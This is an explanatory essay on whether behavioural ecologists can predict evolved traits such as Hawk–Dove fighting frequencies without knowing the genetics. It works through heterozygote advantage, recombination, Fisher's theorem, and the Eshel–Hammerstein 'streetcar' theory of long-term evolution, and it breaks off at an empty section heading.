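# Long-term evolution and the streetcar theory: can biologists ignore genetics when predicting adaptation?

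## Predicting evolved traits without knowing the genes

Behavioural ecologists study animal behaviour as a product of natural selection. They often predict a trait by working out which version would leave its bearers the most offspring, usually without knowing which genes produce it. Population geneticists, who model how the frequencies of gene variants change over generations, object that the rules of inheritance can keep a population from reaching that version. The streetcar theory is a reply to this objection. According to the theory, new mutations remove these obstacles if evolution continues for long enough.

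The textbook case is a contest between two animals over a territory that only one of them can have. To predict how often an animal of that species should fight and how often it should give way, a biologist can, with patience, estimate how many offspring it would gain from the territory and lose from an injury. The genes are harder to identify. Yamazaki, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *QTL‐Based Evidence of Population Genetic Divergence in Male Territorial Aggressiveness*, describe the genetic basis of differences in territorial aggression as largely unexplored in wild animals. They crossed two Japanese populations of the threespine stickleback, a small fish whose males defend nesting territories, and searched the genomes of second-generation hybrids for regions associated with aggressiveness. Only one region passed their statistical test, and only for one measure, the number of bites at an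 intruder.

*Genomic and neurobiological bases of variation in fighting strategies in gamecocks* (Shimmura, Kurachi and colleagues, 2026) compared chickens from two closely related lines bred for cockfighting. One line (23 birds sampled) attacks by jumping and kicking, while the other (22 sampled) presses its neck against the opponent's and holds on. The two lines differed strongly in 42 regions of the genome, which contained 15 candidate genes. None of the 15 differed detectably in activity between the adult brains of the two lines. Separately bred lines also diverge genetically by chance, so some of the 42 regions may have nothing to do with fighting. Biologists could not use results like these to work out how often a cock or a stickleback should fight.

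### Genes, traits and fitness

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up, and its phenotype is its observable traits, including its behaviour. A locus is a position in the genome, and an allele is one of the gene variants that can occupy it.

Haploid organisms, such as bacteria, carry one copy of each locus. When they reproduce without sex, the offspring gets the parent's allele unless a mutation changes it. Diploid organisms, such as fish, birds and mammals, carry two copies, one from each parent, and pass on one of them at random to each offspring. An animal with two copies of the same allele is a homozygote, and one with two different alleles is a heterozygote. If two Aa heterozygotes mate, on average a quarter of their offspring are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa. So if a behaviour depends on having one copy of each allele, on average half the offspring of two parents with that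 behaviour will lack it.

Sex also breaks up combinations of alleles at different loci. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, the chromosomes from its mother and father exchange segments (recombination), so alleles that worked well together in the parent can end up in different offspring. This matters most for traits that many loci affect, which seem to include fighting style in gamecocks.

A type's fitness is its expected number of offspring, which may depend on what the rest of the population does. The classic illustration is the sex ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts that the geneticist R. A. Fisher wanted to know why males and females are about equally common even in species such as the elephant seal, where most males never mate. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if females outnumber males, the average male must leave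 more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce sons get more grandchildren. If males outnumber females, parents who produce daughters have the advantage, which disappears only when the two sexes are equally common. The better sex to produce therefore depends on what other parents are producing. Similarly, fighting is more beneficial against opponents who run away than against those who fight back.

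### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Biologists cannot predict such traits by simply finding the trait value with the highest fitness, because that value changes as the population changes. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price published a method that works for these traits. It is based on the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which is a strategy that, once common, does better than any rare alternative. A "strategy" here is only a rule of behaviour, such as "fight in four meetings out of ten", and the animal need not reason about it. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) traces how the method spread through behavioural ecology within a few years.

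The exact definition uses a little notation, which Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, sets out. Write w(x, y) for the fitness of an individual with strategy x when it meets an individual with strategy y. Then x* is an ESS if, for every alternative y, one of these holds:

- w(x*, x*) > w(y, x*), or
- w(x*, x*) = w(y, x*) and w(x*, y) > w(y, y).

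To see where the conditions come from, suppose that a small fraction ε of the population plays y, that everyone else plays x*, and that individuals meet at random. The average advantage of x* over y is then

(1 − ε)[w(x*, x*) − w(y, x*)] + ε[w(x*, y) − w(y, y)].

While y is rare, ε is tiny, so y's fate depends almost entirely on how the two strategies do against x*. If x* does better against itself than y does, y dies out. If they do equally well, that bracket is zero, and the rare meetings with other y-players determine the outcome. The outcome of the best-known game in the field depends on this tie-break.

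### The Hawk–Dove game

In the Hawk–Dove game two animals compete for a prize that adds V to the winner's fitness. An animal that plays Hawk attacks and carries on until it is injured or the opponent retreats. An animal that plays Dove retreats as soon as the opponent attacks. Two Hawks fight, each has an even chance of injury, and the injured one loses C. Two Doves share the prize. With V = 2 and C = 3, the average payoffs to the animal named on the left are:

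| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −0.5 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

These are additions to a baseline fitness, which is why one of them can be negative.

A population of Doves is not stable, because a rare Hawk gets 2 from each meeting, while Doves get 1 from meeting each other. A population of Hawks is not stable either, because a rare Dove gets 0 from each meeting, while Hawks get −0.5 from meeting each other. Suppose an animal's opponents play Hawk with probability p. Playing Hawk against them yields an average of −0.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − 2.5p, and playing Dove yields 1 − p. The two payoffs are equal when p = 2/3, which is V/C, and each is then 1/3.

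The candidate for the ESS is therefore a mixed strategy, which chooses at random, playing Hawk with probability 2/3 and Dove with probability 1/3. Every strategy earns the same 1/3 against opponents who do this, so the tie-break decides. Against a mutant that plays Hawk with some other probability q, the 2/3 strategy earns more than the mutant does by 1.5(2/3 − q)², which is always positive. It gains by backing off more often when the mutants fight too much, and by taking more prizes when they fight too little. The 2/3 strategy is therefore an ESS, and it is what the biologist predicts.

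Evolving to the ESS does not necessarily make the animals better off. At the ESS, four in nine meetings are fights between two Hawks, so the average payoff is 1/3, compared with 1 in a population of Doves.

A population can also produce the figure of 2/3 in different ways. Every animal might play Hawk two times in three, which makes the population monomorphic (it has one type). Or two thirds of the animals might always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove, which makes it polymorphic (it has several types). A randomly drawn opponent is equally likely to play Hawk in both cases. Grodwohl and Parker note that the early ESS literature was unclear about which of these a mixed ESS described. The difference matters when genetics is taken into account, because a polymorphic population needs a system of inheritance that keeps producing the two types in the right proportions.

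At a mixed ESS, the strategies should have equal payoffs, which field workers can test. Jane Brockmann had watched golden digger wasps, whose females usually dig and stock a burrow alone but sometimes share one until they fight and a single female lays the egg. With Alan Grafen and Richard Dawkins, she modelled this as a game with two strategies, founding a burrow and joining another female's. Grodwohl and Parker report that founders did about twice as well as joiners in her data, so the three dropped the model. They replaced it with one in which a wasp entering a burrow cannot tell whether another female is already stocking it, so sharing is accidental. The new model fitted a population in New Hampshire but not one in Michigan. The three did this work without knowing which genes were involved, and they attributed the first model's failure to their description of the wasps' options rather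 than to inheritance.

### The phenotypic gambit

Nothing in the definition of an ESS refers to genes. To apply it to real animals one has to suppose something about how offspring come to resemble their parents, and in 1984 Grafen spelled out what biologists were supposing. The name he gave it, the phenotypic gambit, borrows from chess, where a gambit is a sacrifice that a player makes in the hope of a better position. In the passage that Grodwohl and Parker quote, making the gambit means studying a trait as if

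- there were one haploid locus, with a distinct allele for each distinct strategy,
- the payoffs gave the number of offspring for each allele, and
- "enough mutation occurred to allow each strategy the opportunity to invade".

If all this were literally true, the Hawk–Dove prediction would be correct. Suppose one allele makes its bearer a Hawk, another makes it a Dove, and the baseline fitness is 5. If half the population are Hawks, a Hawk's fitness is 5.75 and a Dove's is 5.5, so the share of Hawks rises to 51.1% in the next generation. If 80% are Hawks, a Hawk's fitness is 5 and a Dove's is 5.2, so the share falls to 79.4%. The share of Hawks moves towards two thirds from either side. According to Van Cleve, early mathematical work found the same match for haploid, asexual populations with two types in general. Van Cleve does not find this surprising, since natural selection is the only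 force in such a model.

The prediction depends mostly on the assumption that a haploid locus controls the trait. Offspring are then copies of their parent, so a strategy with higher fitness than the others becomes more common, and no shuffling of alleles interferes. Mutation must also supply the alternative strategies. A population of Doves in which no Hawk allele ever arises will stay all Doves, even though Dove is not an evolutionarily stable strategy.

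Biologists who make the gambit treat animals as if they were haploid, betting that the real genetics would lead to the same result. In *Beyond the phenotypic gambit*, Springer, Crespi and Swanson (2011) describe this as assuming that the mechanism of inheritance does not matter to the end point of selection. They regard the assumption as testable, at least for "molecular behaviours" such as the recognition between proteins on sperm and egg, where researchers can trace a change in what the molecules do to particular mutations.

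The phenotypic gambit concerns only the link between genes and behaviour. A prediction can also go wrong because the biologist is mistaken about how the behaviour affects fitness, as happened with the first model of the digger wasps. *Evolutionary game theory of continuous traits from a causal perspective* (2023) treats the behaviour's effect on fitness as a separate assumption, which can bias a model in a different way. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* (2024) uses the term "phenotypic gambit" more narrowly, for the assumption that correlations between observed traits are a good substitute for the genetic correlations between them. Grafen's sense is the one that matters for the ESS.

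### Maynard Smith's defence

Maynard Smith was trained in population genetics and knew what the method left out. On 27 October 1985 he defended it in a letter to Bengt Bengtsson, a theoretical population geneticist who doubted it. He wrote that he was "very hostile" to the view that nobody can discuss the evolution of a trait without knowing its genetics in full detail. He argued that this view would make nonsense of the study of how bodily structures work, and of most of physiology too, and that biologists were never going to know the detailed genetics of animal behaviour. ESS theory assumed "some additive heritability", meaning that some of the variation between individuals comes from alleles whose effects add up, so that offspring tend to take after their parents. He granted that this was "a bit hand-waving, but it is the best we can do".

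The comparison with physiology seems right, within limits. Biologists can explain what a heart valve is for without knowing the genes that shape it, and it would be odd to hold behaviour to a stricter standard. His forecast about the genetics looks less safe than it did in 1985, now that researchers can sequence the genomes of 45 gamecocks to study how they fight, although the results also show how much is left to learn. But the letter is mainly an argument about what research is feasible, and the best available method can still make wrong predictions. The haploid calculation works because offspring are exact copies of their parents, which is a much stronger condition than a tendency to resemble them.

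Geoff Parker, who built some of the first models of animal contests, answered the geneticists differently. He argued that both sides simplify: ESS theorists give up genetic rigour to consider rich sets of strategies, while population geneticists keep the genetics but limit the strategies to make the mathematics manageable, which leaves their models of little use for studying complicated behaviour. This is a fair description of both approaches, but it doesn't establish whether the biologist at the territory can trust the number 2/3.

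Most animals whose fights biologists want to predict are diploid and reproduce sexually, and many genes probably affect how they fight. Suppose such a population plays the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 3. Each offspring inherits only half of each parent's alleles, recombination breaks up successful combinations, and perhaps no existing genotype makes an animal play Hawk two-thirds of the time. Does the population still reach the ESS?

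## How inheritance can keep a population from its best trait

*Genetic versus phenotypic models of selection* starts by noting that once a model includes the rules of inheritance, selection need not lead to an ESS or even to a fitness maximum. The simplest case needs only one locus with two alleles.

### Heterozygote advantage

Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and S, and that AA animals have a fitness of 0.9, AS animals 1.0 and SS animals 0.2. This is heterozygote advantage, in which animals with two different alleles are fitter than animals with two copies of either. A biologist who made the phenotypic gambit would treat the AS animals' trait as if it had its own allele and predict that the whole population ends up with that trait.

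Suppose the population consisted entirely of AS animals. If they mate at random, a quarter of their offspring are AA, half are AS and a quarter are SS, so the mean fitness of the newborns is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.775. Few of the SS offspring reproduce, so S becomes rarer. In the next generation, the frequency of S is 38.7% and mean fitness is 0.843.

To find where this stops, write q for the frequency of S. Under random mating, the other allele in the same animal is S with probability q and A with probability 1 − q. The average fitness of animals carrying each allele is then

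- for A: 0.9(1 − q) + 1.0q
- for S: 1.0(1 − q) + 0.2q

The two are equal when 0.8q = 0.1(1 − q), which gives q = 1/9. S spreads when it is rarer than that, because nearly all its copies are in AS animals, and declines when it is more common, because too many are in SS animals. At q = 1/9, about 79% of newborns are AA, 20% are AS and 1% are SS, and mean fitness is about 0.911.

Bürger (2013) explains in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* that a population with both alleles ends up at this point wherever it starts. For one locus with random mating and constant fitnesses, mean fitness never falls from one generation of newborns to the next. No other frequencies of A and S would give randomly mating animals a higher mean fitness, yet only one newborn in five has the best genotype. In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch uses this case to separate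 two claims that are easy to confuse: that a population's mean fitness is as high as it can be, and that every individual has the best available trait.

The numbers are close to those for a human haemoglobin gene in places where malaria is common. People with two copies of the S allele have sickle-cell anaemia, and people with one copy are resistant to malaria. The University of Washington's *Evolutionary Genetics (Genome 453) Homework 3 Key* reproduces counts that Cavalli-Sforza and Bodmer published in 1971 for West African populations. Among 30,923 people, 67 were SS, compared with about 251 expected under random mating. Dividing the observed number for each genotype by the expected number, then scaling the results so that AS equals 1, gives a fitness of 0.92 for AA and 0.25 for SS. In a slightly larger sample that includes carriers of the rarer haemoglobin C allele, the figures are 0.90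 and 0.20.

The University of Washington course uses the first pair of estimates to predict that S should have a frequency of 10.1%, close to the observed 9.1%. The course presents this match as one of the most convincing demonstrations of such an equilibrium in humans, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the expected counts come from the allele frequencies of the same people. Fitnesses calculated this way always put the equilibrium at the observed frequency, apart from rounding. The shortage of SS people is better evidence, together with the malaria resistance that would explain why AS people do better than AA people. A population in this position will keep producing children with sickle-cell disease unless a new allele provides the resistance without the anaemia.

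### Recombination between loci that interact

Haploid organisms have no heterozygotes, so they avoid this problem. If they mate, however, recombination can cause another problem when there is epistasis, meaning that an allele's effect depends on the alleles elsewhere in the genome.

In a hypothetical haploid species, allele A makes an individual kick its opponents, while allele a makes it hold on to them. At another locus, allele B gives it strong legs, while allele b gives it a strong neck. AB and ab individuals have a fitness of 1. Ab individuals kick with weak legs, aB individuals hold on with weak necks, and both have a fitness of 0.5.

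In a population that is half AB and half ab, every individual has a fitness of 1. Half of all matings are between an AB and an ab. If recombination is free, as it is when the loci are on different chromosomes, half the offspring of those matings get a mismatched pair of alleles, Ab or aB. These offspring make up a quarter of the next generation, so mean fitness falls from 1 to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

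The general rule, which Bürger derives, uses a measure of how far the alleles at the two loci go together:

D = (frequency of AB × frequency of ab) − (frequency of Ab × frequency of aB).

Each generation, recombination lowers the frequencies of AB and ab by rD each and raises those of Ab and aB by the same amount, where r is the probability that recombination separates the two loci. Here D is 1/4 and r is 1/2, so AB and ab each drop from 0.5 to 0.375.

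If AB and ab stayed exactly equal in number, mean fitness would fall further, to 0.839 in the next generation, and then level off at about 0.820, where selection removes mismatched individuals as fast as recombination produces them. In practice, either AB or ab would get ahead by chance and keep gaining until it took over, which would return mean fitness to 1.

Recombination can also hold a population back permanently. Suppose everyone is ab, and a few AB individuals appear with a fitness of 1.1. They nearly always mate with ab individuals, and recombination reduces the share of AB offspring from a half to a quarter. AB's share of the population is therefore multiplied by 1.1 × 1/2 = 0.55 each generation, and AB disappears. AB would have to be more than twice as fit as ab to spread. *Bistability in two-locus models with selection, mutation, and recombination* (2010) describes a model that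 also includes mutation, in which a population can settle in either a fitter or a less fit state. More recombination lowers mean fitness in the fitter state.

### Moran's results

In 1964 P. A. P. Moran proved three negative results about the standard model with two loci. As Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists them:

- mean fitness does not depend on the allele frequencies alone
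- the states in which a population stops changing do not, in general, correspond to stationary values of mean fitness, such as its peaks
- mean fitness may fall from one generation to the next.

The kickers and holders illustrate all three, although they are haploid and the standard model is diploid. The first round of mating leaves every allele at a frequency of one half but lowers mean fitness from 1 to 0.875. The evenly balanced population settles at a mean fitness of 0.820, although having fewer mismatched individuals would still raise it.

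Moran was attacking the adaptive landscape, a picture Sewall Wright had introduced in 1932. In the version now common in textbooks, each point on a map stands for a set of allele frequencies, the height there is mean fitness, and selection moves the population uphill. If two populations with the same allele frequencies can differ in mean fitness, a point on the map has no single height. According to Birch, Moran thought his results debunked the whole idea.

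How much this matters depends on how strongly the loci interact. Bürger reports that without epistasis, when the fitness effects of the loci add up, mean fitness rises until the population reaches an equilibrium. In *Convergence of multilocus systems under weak epistasis or weak selection*, Nagylaki and colleagues (1999) proved that, for any number of loci, if either epistasis or selection is weak enough, the population always settles at some equilibrium and cannot cycle, apart from certain exceptional cases. Weak interactions also make the losses small. If the mismatched types had a fitness of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the first drop would be from 1 to 0.9975.

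This is only partly reassuring for the biologist at the territory, because the equilibrium could be one like the A/S equilibrium, and the proof assumes constant fitnesses, which excludes games such as Hawk–Dove. When selection is weak compared with recombination, alleles at different loci are combined almost at random, and geneticists have tended to associate this condition with stability. *Stable cycling in quasi-linkage equilibrium* (2019) gives a counterexample involving gene conversion, in which one copy of a stretch of DNA overwrites another. The alleles in this example stay combined almost at random, but the population keeps fluctuating.

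### Genotypes that cannot produce the ESS

In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 3, the ESS is to play Hawk two thirds of the time. A population may be unable to reach this frequency with the genotypes it has. For example, if its most aggressive genotype plays Hawk only half the time, the population as a whole cannot play Hawk more often than that.

Even a population with both Hawks and Doves may be unable to reach the best proportion of each. Suppose that in a diploid species Aa animals always play Hawk, while AA and aa animals always play Dove. If A has frequency p, random mating makes a fraction 2p(1 − p) of the newborns Aa, which is at most one half. So no mixture of the two alleles can make two thirds of the newborns Hawks.

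The population gets stuck at one half Hawks. At that point Hawks are fitter than Doves, and in the haploid population this advantage was enough to raise their share towards two thirds. Here, half the Hawks' eggs and sperm carry A and half carry a, so the two alleles remain equally common and half of every later generation are Hawks.

A small change in the genetics lets the population reach the ESS. If AA animals are Hawks too, the population is at the ESS when a third of its members are aa, which random mating produces when a has a frequency of about 0.58. As Van Cleve explains, Eshel and Lessard showed that, for a single diploid locus with any number of alleles, a population can stably maintain the ESS if some set of allele frequencies produces it. The result extends to several loci if their effects on behaviour are additive.

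So diploid inheritance is not an obstacle in itself, and the haploid shortcut often gives the right answer even though it assumes the wrong genetics. But the two species in this example have the same two behaviours and the same payoffs, so a biologist who knew nothing about their genes would predict two thirds for both and be wrong about one.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Biologists who believed that selection reliably improves populations often cited R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, published in 1930. The theorem is usually shortened to the claim that a population's mean fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, which measures how much individuals differ in fitness because of their genes. Because a variance cannot be negative, the theorem seemed to imply that populations always become better adapted, and even, as Van Cleve recounts,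 that fitness reaches a maximum in the long run. W. D. Hamilton appealed to this idea in the paper that introduced his theory of kin selection, which explains how helping relatives can evolve.

Fisher's theorem is narrower than that, and Birch notes that Fisher never regarded it as a maximisation principle. It covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher ascribed to changes in gene frequency. This part is how much mean fitness would change if alleles became more or less common while each allele's average effect on fitness stayed the same. It equals the additive genetic variance, the portion of the variance in fitness due to those average effects. Later mathematical work confirmed that the theorem is correct on this reading. But the average effects usually change as selection proceeds, and the theorem leaves out how those changes affect mean fitness.

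The examples above show how large the omitted part can be. At the A/S equilibrium, individual fitnesses range from 0.2 to 1.0, but A and S have the same average effect, so the additive variance is zero. The theorem correctly gives no further improvement, even though four fifths of newborns lack the best genotype. In the population of half AB and half ab, everyone has the same fitness, so the variance is again zero, but mean fitness falls by 0.125 because recombination changes the combinations of alleles.

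Mean fitness can fall even without sexual reproduction. In the haploid Hawk–Dove population with a baseline fitness of 5 and 50% Hawks, Hawks have higher fitness than Doves, so the variance in fitness is positive. But as Hawks increase to 51.1%, mean fitness drops from 5.625 to about 5.608 because everyone meets more Hawks. Fisher's theorem therefore cannot be the reason to expect a population to reach an ESS, though this is no objection to the ESS itself, which does not require high mean fitness.

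### Lewontin's objections

The population geneticist Richard Lewontin was the first to bring game theory into biology, in 1961. By the mid-1960s he had lost faith in it and in the optimality methods that ecologists were using widely. According to Grodwohl and Parker, one reason was that an optimality argument identifies the best point for a population but doesn't show whether the population will reach it. Another was that a trait can match a prediction by coincidence.

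The first objection is exactly the problem with the two Hawk–Dove species. The second is harder to assess in general, because it depends on how precise a prediction is and how often researchers test it. The digger wasp model, which fitted one of two populations, would have done little to change his mind.

In 1972 Lewontin spent a term at Sussex, the university of his friend Maynard Smith, where he worked on the basics of the new ESS theory. In 1975–76 the mathematician Ilan Eshel visited Lewontin's laboratory at Harvard and tried to derive an exact genetic basis for the principle that parents invest equally in sons and daughters. Lewontin wrote in a report to the Atomic Energy Commission, which was funding him, that Eshel's ESS results "rarely" corresponded to stable equilibria in genetic systems. Grodwohl and Parker infer that he considered ESS models unreliable from then on. He published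 his concerns in a 1982 review of Maynard Smith's book on the subject.

It is hard to know how much weight to put on "rarely", because the remark was about mathematical models, and how often a mismatch turns up in them depends on which genetic systems the modeller chooses. Eshel and Lessard's result for a single locus is much more favourable to the ESS. So are some simulations of sex determination that Eric Charnov and Jim Bull ran in the 1970s. The genotype frequencies changed for about six generations and then stopped, at values that depended entirely on where they had started. Yet the sex ratio at every one of these equilibria was one half, as Fisher's argument predicts.

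Eshel retained the ESS because the genetic models that contradicted it assumed a fixed set of alleles, whereas real populations keep acquiring new ones by mutation.

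## Short-term evolution, long-term evolution and the streetcar comparison

Eshel's answer to the geneticists depends on the distinction between short-term and long-term evolution. Short-term evolution is change in the frequencies of a fixed set of alleles or genotypes, usually those already in the population. The changes in A and S, and in the kickers and holders, were short-term evolution because no new alleles entered those populations. According to *Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection* (2010), short-term evolution can also include mutation, as long as the mutation only produces alleles from a finite list.

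Long-term evolution is the sequence of moves from one short-term equilibrium to the next as new mutations invade. Each successful mutation changes the set of alleles, and short-term evolution then starts again with the new set. A population that has stopped evolving in the short term may therefore still change a lot in the long term.

### Why a stable population can still change

An equilibrium is internally stable if it recovers from small changes in the frequencies of the alleles already present. The A/S equilibrium is internally stable because S declines when its frequency is above 1/9 and spreads when it is below 1/9.

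An internally stable equilibrium is externally stable if it also resists invasion by new alleles. Suppose a mutation produces a third allele, N, which protects against malaria without causing anaemia, so that AN, SN and NN animals all have a fitness of 1.0. The population's mean fitness is 0.911, so while N is rare, it multiplies by 1.0/0.911, or about 1.10, each generation. This factor is N's invasion fitness, λ. A rare mutant spreads if its λ is above 1.

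If N starts at a frequency of 0.1%, it reaches 50% after about 85 generations. Its spread then slows, because more and more of the remaining copies of A and S are in animals that also carry N and have a fitness of 1.0. N takes well over a thousand generations to reach 99%, but it eventually replaces both old alleles. Every animal then has the fitness that only AS animals had before, as a biologist who made the phenotypic gambit would have predicted.

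Van Cleve uses a case like this to show that an internally stable equilibrium need not be externally stable. Internal stability depends only on how A and S do relative to each other, so it places no limit on how well a third allele can do.

However, some useful alleles cannot invade. Suppose NN animals have a fitness of 1.0, but AN and SN animals have a fitness of only 0.9. While N is rare, almost every copy is in an AN or SN animal, so λ is 0.9/0.911, or about 0.99. Selection therefore eliminates N, even though the population would be better off if every animal had two copies of it.

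A new allele can also raise the share of Hawks in the diploid Hawk–Dove species that was stuck at one half Hawks because only Aa animals play Hawk. If the baseline fitness is 5, Hawks in that population have a fitness of 5.75, compared with a mean of 5.625. Suppose a mutation produces an allele H that makes every carrier a Hawk. Its λ is 5.75/5.625, or about 1.02, so it spreads and the share of Hawks rises. Hawks lose their advantage when they make up two thirds of the population, which happens when H reaches a frequency of about 18%. The population is then at the ESS, with all three alleles still present.

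### The streetcar

Peter Hammerstein, a mathematician who worked as a theoretical biologist, compared long-term evolution to a streetcar ride. The game theorist Reinhard Selten presented the comparison at a Nobel seminar in December 1994, in a talk he and Hammerstein had prepared together. The talk appears in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). The stops represent internally stable states. At a temporary stop, some passengers get off, others get on, and the car moves on after a while. It stays much longer at the terminal stop. In the A/S example, N gets on, and A and S get off.

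The temporary stops depend on the genetics, which is why only one of the two diploid Hawk–Dove species halts at one half Hawks.

Recombination can also create a stop. It did so in the ab population of holders, which AB individuals could not invade even though they were 10% fitter. If the two loci were close enough on a chromosome that recombination separated them less than about 9% of the time, AB would spread and the streetcar would not stop there.

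A mutation restarts the car if its λ is above 1 and its spread changes the trait. In the ab population, such a mutation could be a new allele at the first locus that raises fitness to 1.1 in combination with b. Recombination cannot break up this combination while everyone carries b, so the new allele's λ is 1.1.

Selten and Hammerstein define the terminal stop as a state in which no invading mutant can change how often animals use each strategy. Genes can go on changing as long as the population's behaviour stays the same. This is a sensible definition for a biologist who wants to predict how often animals fight and doesn't care which alleles are responsible.

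Whether a stop is terminal depends on which mutations we consider possible. If mutation could produce only alleles A and S, the A/S equilibrium would be a terminal stop. If mutation can also produce N, that equilibrium is a temporary stop, and the all-N population is also temporary if some further allele can give a fitness of 1.05.

The ESS of the Hawk–Dove game is relative in the same way. Suppose a mutation lets an animal play Hawk when it was on the territory first and Dove when it arrived second. Each happens half the time. In a population playing Hawk two thirds of the time, this mutant earns 1/3, the same as everyone else. But two mutants never fight each other, and they earn an average of 1 each when they meet. An animal with the old mixed strategy earns only 2/3 against a mutant, so by the tie-break in the definition, the old strategy is no longer an ESS. A biologist who leaves the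 mutant's strategy off the list will mistake a temporary stop for the terminal one, however good the genetic theory is.

### Who developed the idea

Eshel trained as a mathematician in Israel and took a doctorate at Stanford. According to Grodwohl and Parker, he belonged to a school that wanted mathematically exact models of population genetics, but he thought the important questions were about traits, such as how herds respond to predators. The difficulty was that conclusions from purely phenotypic models were unlikely to hold when the genetics was complicated, while exact genetic models, which usually covered no more than two loci, were unlikely to apply to the many adaptations whose genetic basis was unknown.

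His collaborator Marcus Feldman, a population geneticist at Stanford, also distrusted simple genetic assumptions, so the defence of the ESS came partly from the side that had attacked it. *Population Genetics and Sociobiology* (2002), a history of the dispute, presents Feldman as a leading example of the geneticists who insist that biologists cannot overlook genetic complexity.

In 1984 Eshel and Feldman studied new mutants in models with two loci. Selten and Hammerstein credit them with being the first to ask when an equilibrium that is stable without mutation is also stable against mutants. Eshel and Feldman found that if a population is at an internally stable state close enough to an ESS, a mutation that upsets this state tends at first to move the population towards the ESS. Selten and Hammerstein call this an ingenious step but add that the results did not yet go very far. The direction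 in which a mutation first moves a population does not determine where the population will end up.

Uri Liberman extended the study of external stability to more than two loci in 1988. In 1991 Eshel wrote about short-term and long-term evolution in a chapter on complex genetic systems, for a book that Selten edited. Hammerstein and Selten then proved two theorems about which states can be terminal stops, while writing a survey of evolutionary game theory for a handbook that appeared in 1994.

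In 1996 the *Journal of Mathematical Biology* published a group of papers on the subject, including ones by Eshel, by Hammerstein, and by Matessi and Di Pasquale. Franz Weissing was more cautious and, according to Van Cleve, saw a potentially serious limitation in results that cover only two behaviours, because games with three or more can be much less orderly.

Eshel, Feldman and Aviv Bergman briefly stated the whole position in *Long-Term Evolution, Short-Term Evolution, and Population Genetic Theory* (1998). In the working-paper version, Bergman, Eshel and Feldman (1997) treat most of population genetic theory as a theory of short-term evolution and use long-term evolution to connect it with the ESS. On this view, Lewontin could be right that an ESS rarely matches a stable equilibrium for a given set of alleles, and Maynard Smith could still be right to look for the ESS.

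Grodwohl and Parker say that many people thought this solved the problem, but suspect that it mostly reassured biologists who were already comfortable with the ESS. The division of labour leaves a practical difficulty, because a field biologist wants to predict the behaviour of animals alive now, whose population could be at a temporary or final stop.

### Wright's shifting balance theory

Sewall Wright had also argued that selection can leave a population in a poor state and that some further process must get it out. In his adaptive landscape, a population may climb a low peak, and selection uses up the genetic variation the population would need to reach another. Wright's solution was the shifting balance theory, in which a species is divided into small, partly isolated groups. Chance changes in allele frequencies can move one group off the low peak and within reach of a higher one, and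 migrants can then spread its successful combination of alleles. Grodwohl and Parker note that this resembles Eshel's scheme, since both involve trial and error.

The two theories rely on different processes, though, and each process can help a population in situations where the other cannot. Wright's theory needs a divided population, whereas long-term evolution can take place in a single large population that mates at random. The A/S population is already at the highest peak that A and S allow, so it needs a new allele, and dividing it into groups would not help.

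Either way could save the ab population. In a small isolated group, AB might become common by chance. Its bearers would then mostly mate with each other, so recombination would rarely break up the combination, and AB would take over the group without any new mutation.

### The argument step by step

The case for ignoring genetics can be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. After each successful mutation, the population settles at an internally stable equilibrium before the next one arrives.
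2. If the trait at this equilibrium is not a fitness optimum or an ESS, some possible mutation can invade and change it. If the trait is a fitness optimum or an ESS, no possible mutation can.
3. Mutations that can invade do arise, and enough of them survive the first generations, when chance can eliminate even a beneficial allele.
4. The resulting moves take the population to a fitness optimum or an ESS, instead of going on for ever or leading somewhere else.
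5. The populations that biologists study have had time to complete these moves, and the optimum or ESS has not moved in the meantime.

Conclusion: biologists can predict a trait by finding the fitness optimum or the ESS, without knowing which genes affect the trait.

The theorems concern premise 2. Premise 1 is partly about timing. Van Cleve points out that how rare mutations have to be depends on the strength of selection and the size of the population. N rose slowly from 50% to 99%, which suggests that mutations can have to be very rare, even when an allele starts with a 10% advantage.

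Premises 2 and 3 by themselves support the weaker conclusion that a population cannot stay for ever at an equilibrium where the trait is neither a fitness optimum nor an ESS. This describes what a lasting endpoint must look like, but does not show that any population has reached one. According to Grodwohl and Parker, Eshel admitted that long-term evolution does not guarantee that any real population is at an ESS. Selten and Hammerstein likewise describe only where the process must end up if it converges.

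*Elastic, not plastic species* questions premise 4 on the grounds that evolution may create new obstacles faster than it removes old ones. In its example, sexual selection favours larger bodies, which have more trouble getting rid of heat, and the alleles that help them lose heat have harmful side effects. A new allele without side effects allows the population to evolve larger bodies. But selection also keeps favouring the harmful alleles, so the population has more of them when it reaches its next stop. The paper leaves open whether obstacles are created faster than they are removed in nature.

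It does suggest, from the fossil record, that the car usually stays at a stop unless a new species splits off. Long periods without change are weak evidence for this, because a species at its terminal stop would not change either. To tell a temporary stop from the terminal one, we would need to know whether the unchanging trait was a fitness optimum or an ESS.

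## What has been proved about the endpoints

At a terminal stop, no possible mutation can invade and change how the animals behave. To find which traits a population could have there, a theorist must determine whether a rare mutant would spread. In an asexual haploid species, this only requires comparing the mutant's fitness with everyone else's. In a sexual diploid species, the same allele can have different effects in different carriers, and recombination keeps moving it from one set of alleles to another. Eshel and Feldman found that the comparison takes almost the same form despite these complications.

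### A population stuck at 40% Hawk

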